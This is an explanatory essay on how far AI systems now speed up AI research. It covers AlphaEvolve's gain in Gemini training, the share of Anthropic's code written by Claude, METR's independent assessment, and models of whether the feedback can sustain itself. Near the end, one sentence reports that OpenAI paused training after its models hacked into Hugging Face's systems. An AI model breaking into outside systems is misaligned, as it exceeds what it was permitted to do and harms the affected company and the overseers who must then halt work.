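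One of these programs was part of the software that trains Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers, which the software has to split into tiles small enough for the chip to handle. The best tile size depends on the shape of the tables, and engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve found rules that made the multiplication 23 per cent faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

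The second figure is so much smaller because the operation took up only a small part of the training time. If that part was f, and the operation then ran 1.23 times as fast, the saving was

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so f ≈ 0.053

Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

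A model has therefore helped to train its own successors, but the gain was modest. It would take 69 independent savings of 1 per cent to halve the training time. That many savings is conceivable, because *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes most gains in training efficiency to many small changes that add up. Faster training does not in itself make Gemini better at finding the next improvement, although Google could use the computing it saves to train a slightly better model.

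### What Anthropic has counted

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared version the company uses, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines it could trace to Claude. Other programs generated some of the remaining lines, so people wrote less than 20 per cent. By September, according to the filing, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of contributions.

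The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in the third quarter the average per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless calculated from the eightfold rise that coding agents had more than doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic could get done. He assumed that the new lines of code were as good and as concise as the old ones, which Anthropic's warning puts in doubt. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

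Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The comparison between models is informative because the task stayed the same. But 52 is not an estimate of how much faster Anthropic can train Claude, because the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved. AlphaEvolve had to improve on rules that Google's engineers had already worked on, and it saved 1 per cent.

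Staff estimates are less reliable still. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that someone outside the company run such surveys. By October, informal Slack polls put the productivity multiple at about 12.

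METR (2026) found that developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can be quite unreliable. In early 2025, it had found that open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later study, some of the same developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, but the uncertainty range was 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thought the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most may have been missing from the experiment.

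### Who chooses what to try

A researcher who asks Claude to speed up a program has already made the most important decision. Anthropic tried to measure how often Claude does more than carry out such requests. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale Anthropic used, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

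Anthropic had its own models rate records of its work, including Slack messages, on the scale. It concluded that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude either led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured.

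The word "leads" can therefore give the wrong impression. If someone tells Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and Claude diagnoses and fixes the fault, Claude has led the task, but a person decided that the run was worth saving. The figure shows that people now give Claude larger pieces of work, but it provides little information about who sets the direction.

OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, saying that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI's next goal, an AI researcher by March 2028, is much more ambitious, because an intern needs somebody to define the task.

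Anthropic has tested judgment more directly, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent the following April.

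These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If we assume that a working day contains equal numbers of each, a model with these scores would win about 42 per cent overall. A researcher would do worse on that day by handing every decision to the model, but better by knowing when to ask it. The improvement between models is evidence of better judgment, although the judge was also a Claude model and might favour the kind of step Claude would take.

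The most impressive case in *When AI builds itself* is a study of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, then scored each method by how much of that gap it closed. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

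But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, so the agents could try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score. Much of the skill in research lies in finding a question for which a higher score would be meaningful. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Nearly all of the laboratories' figures are self-reported. The main exception is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR carried out at Anthropic's invitation. A small team spent 11 weeks examining test scores, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

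METR used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. The comparison included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| Estimate | What it compares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 times | An employee's output with and without AI, March 2026 | Anthropic's survey of 130 staff |
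| About 12 times | The same, October 2026 | Informal Slack polls |
| 1.7 times | Recent and earlier rates of model improvement | Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 times | The same, with newer unreleased models | METR |
| 1.4 times | The same, with other companies' models included | METR |

The staff estimates are much higher partly because they measure something else. Even if everyone at a company wrote reports 12 times as fast, the company would not make decisions 12 times as fast.

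METR's figure is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two reasons why METR thought the figure might be too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Faster progress in AI doesn't by itself show that AI caused it, because a good idea about training can speed up progress whether a person or an AI system has it. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

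METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change at Anthropic. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that it also considered a wave of hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone had then made progress

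1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times as fast.

This greatly reduces the apparent conflict with Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. In the system card, the safety report it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the card also put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A factor of 1.72 is consistent with both statements.

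Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

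Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent, the most important number in the assessment, and have to rely on METR's judgment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a list of what works would be valuable to a competitor. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the removal made the work harder to verify.

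### What limits progress now

Engineers at Anthropic merged 45 times as much code as before, yet the models improved only about twice as fast. Amdahl's law shows how both can be true. Suppose that writing code once took half of all the time needed for research, and that it became 45 times as fast while everything else stayed the same. The whole process would then speed up by a factor of

1/(0.5 + 0.5/45) ≈ 1.96

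The assumption that writing code takes half the time is invented, and the figure of 45 surely overstates the gain. But even if writing code took no time, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast. Writing code has probably stopped being the main limit, and further progress depends more on the rest of the work.

The rest does not seem to lack ideas. Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them and then decide whether to believe the results. Anthropic found that reviewing code became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much of it. In an internal study from October, summarized in iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), the company estimated that some teams could need more than half the working week to read everything Claude produced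 in interactive sessions.

The same study found that agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. This is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it seems, because an agent that works for ten minutes and then waits forty for a reply is idle 80 per cent of the time, though the person may be directing four other agents during the wait. The time people spend managing AI is more telling. Setting up, directing and supervising it took up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn.

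Choosing what to try now limits progress more than writing code does, if choosing includes deciding which results to trust. Claude outperforms skilled people at speeding up a training program, but in most comparisons it does worse than a researcher who has chosen well. McCandlish reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This suggests that AI still falls short of the ability to do AI theory that Yudkowsky required in 2008.

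It is less clear that judgment is the tightest limit. A laboratory with excellent judgment would still have to wait for its experiments to finish and pay for the computing. METR saw no sign that computing, data or a lack of better algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the assessment and wasn't confident. Its analysis of these obstacles is among the material Anthropic removed.

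Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if Claude never develops good judgment. Great ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most of the work in between is scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude did that work, people would only have to set directions, and each person could direct much more of it. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time supports the argument, since nobody needed a new theory to find it. But a company that can test a thousand small changes cheaply still has to decide which of them to risk in a training run that takes months, and more changes mean more of these decisions.

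### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. AI can still double the pace of research while depending on people to keep it going.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would need 12 months to produce each new generation of models without AI, and that its current models cut this to 6. The next generation helps 1.5 times as much, but the remaining improvements are twice as hard to find. The generation after that then takes

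6 × 2/1.5 = 8 months

and the acceleration is over. If the improvements are only 1.2 times as hard, it takes 4.8 months, and the one after that 3.84. If the same ratios held forever, an infinite number of generations would fit into 30 months.

Genewein and colleagues call growth of this kind hyperbolic, because the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They point out that in real systems friction usually slows such growth long before it becomes infinite, so the curve ends up S-shaped. Nobody knows at what point that would happen for AI research, which AI has only just begun to automate. A single measured speed-up, such as METR's 1.9, can't distinguish continued acceleration from growth that soon slows, because both begin with a model generation that arrives early. Telling them apart requires comparing how much each new model helps with how much harder the next improvement has become.

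Better research is also only one source of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing a given sum buys grows about 1.5 times a year, that spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and that better algorithms make each unit of computing go about 3 times as far. Together these multiply "effective" computing by

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times a year

If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress alone, the last factor would become 3 × 3 = 9, and the total would be about 34. Overall progress, measured by how quickly effective computing doubles, would be only about 45 per cent faster. To double the overall pace without also bringing better chips or more money, AI would have to more than triple the pace of algorithmic progress. These estimates are for the whole field, not for Anthropic, but they show why a large gain inside the laboratory can look smaller from outside.

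The people in charge can also slow the feedback loop by pausing training, whatever the models are able to do. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI had paused some of its training after its models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a further filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the first is partly a forecast.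 It means that Anthropic expects its next models to help more. Whether the feedback lasts depends on how much that help grows and how much harder the next improvements are to find, and neither statement gives a figure for that difficulty.
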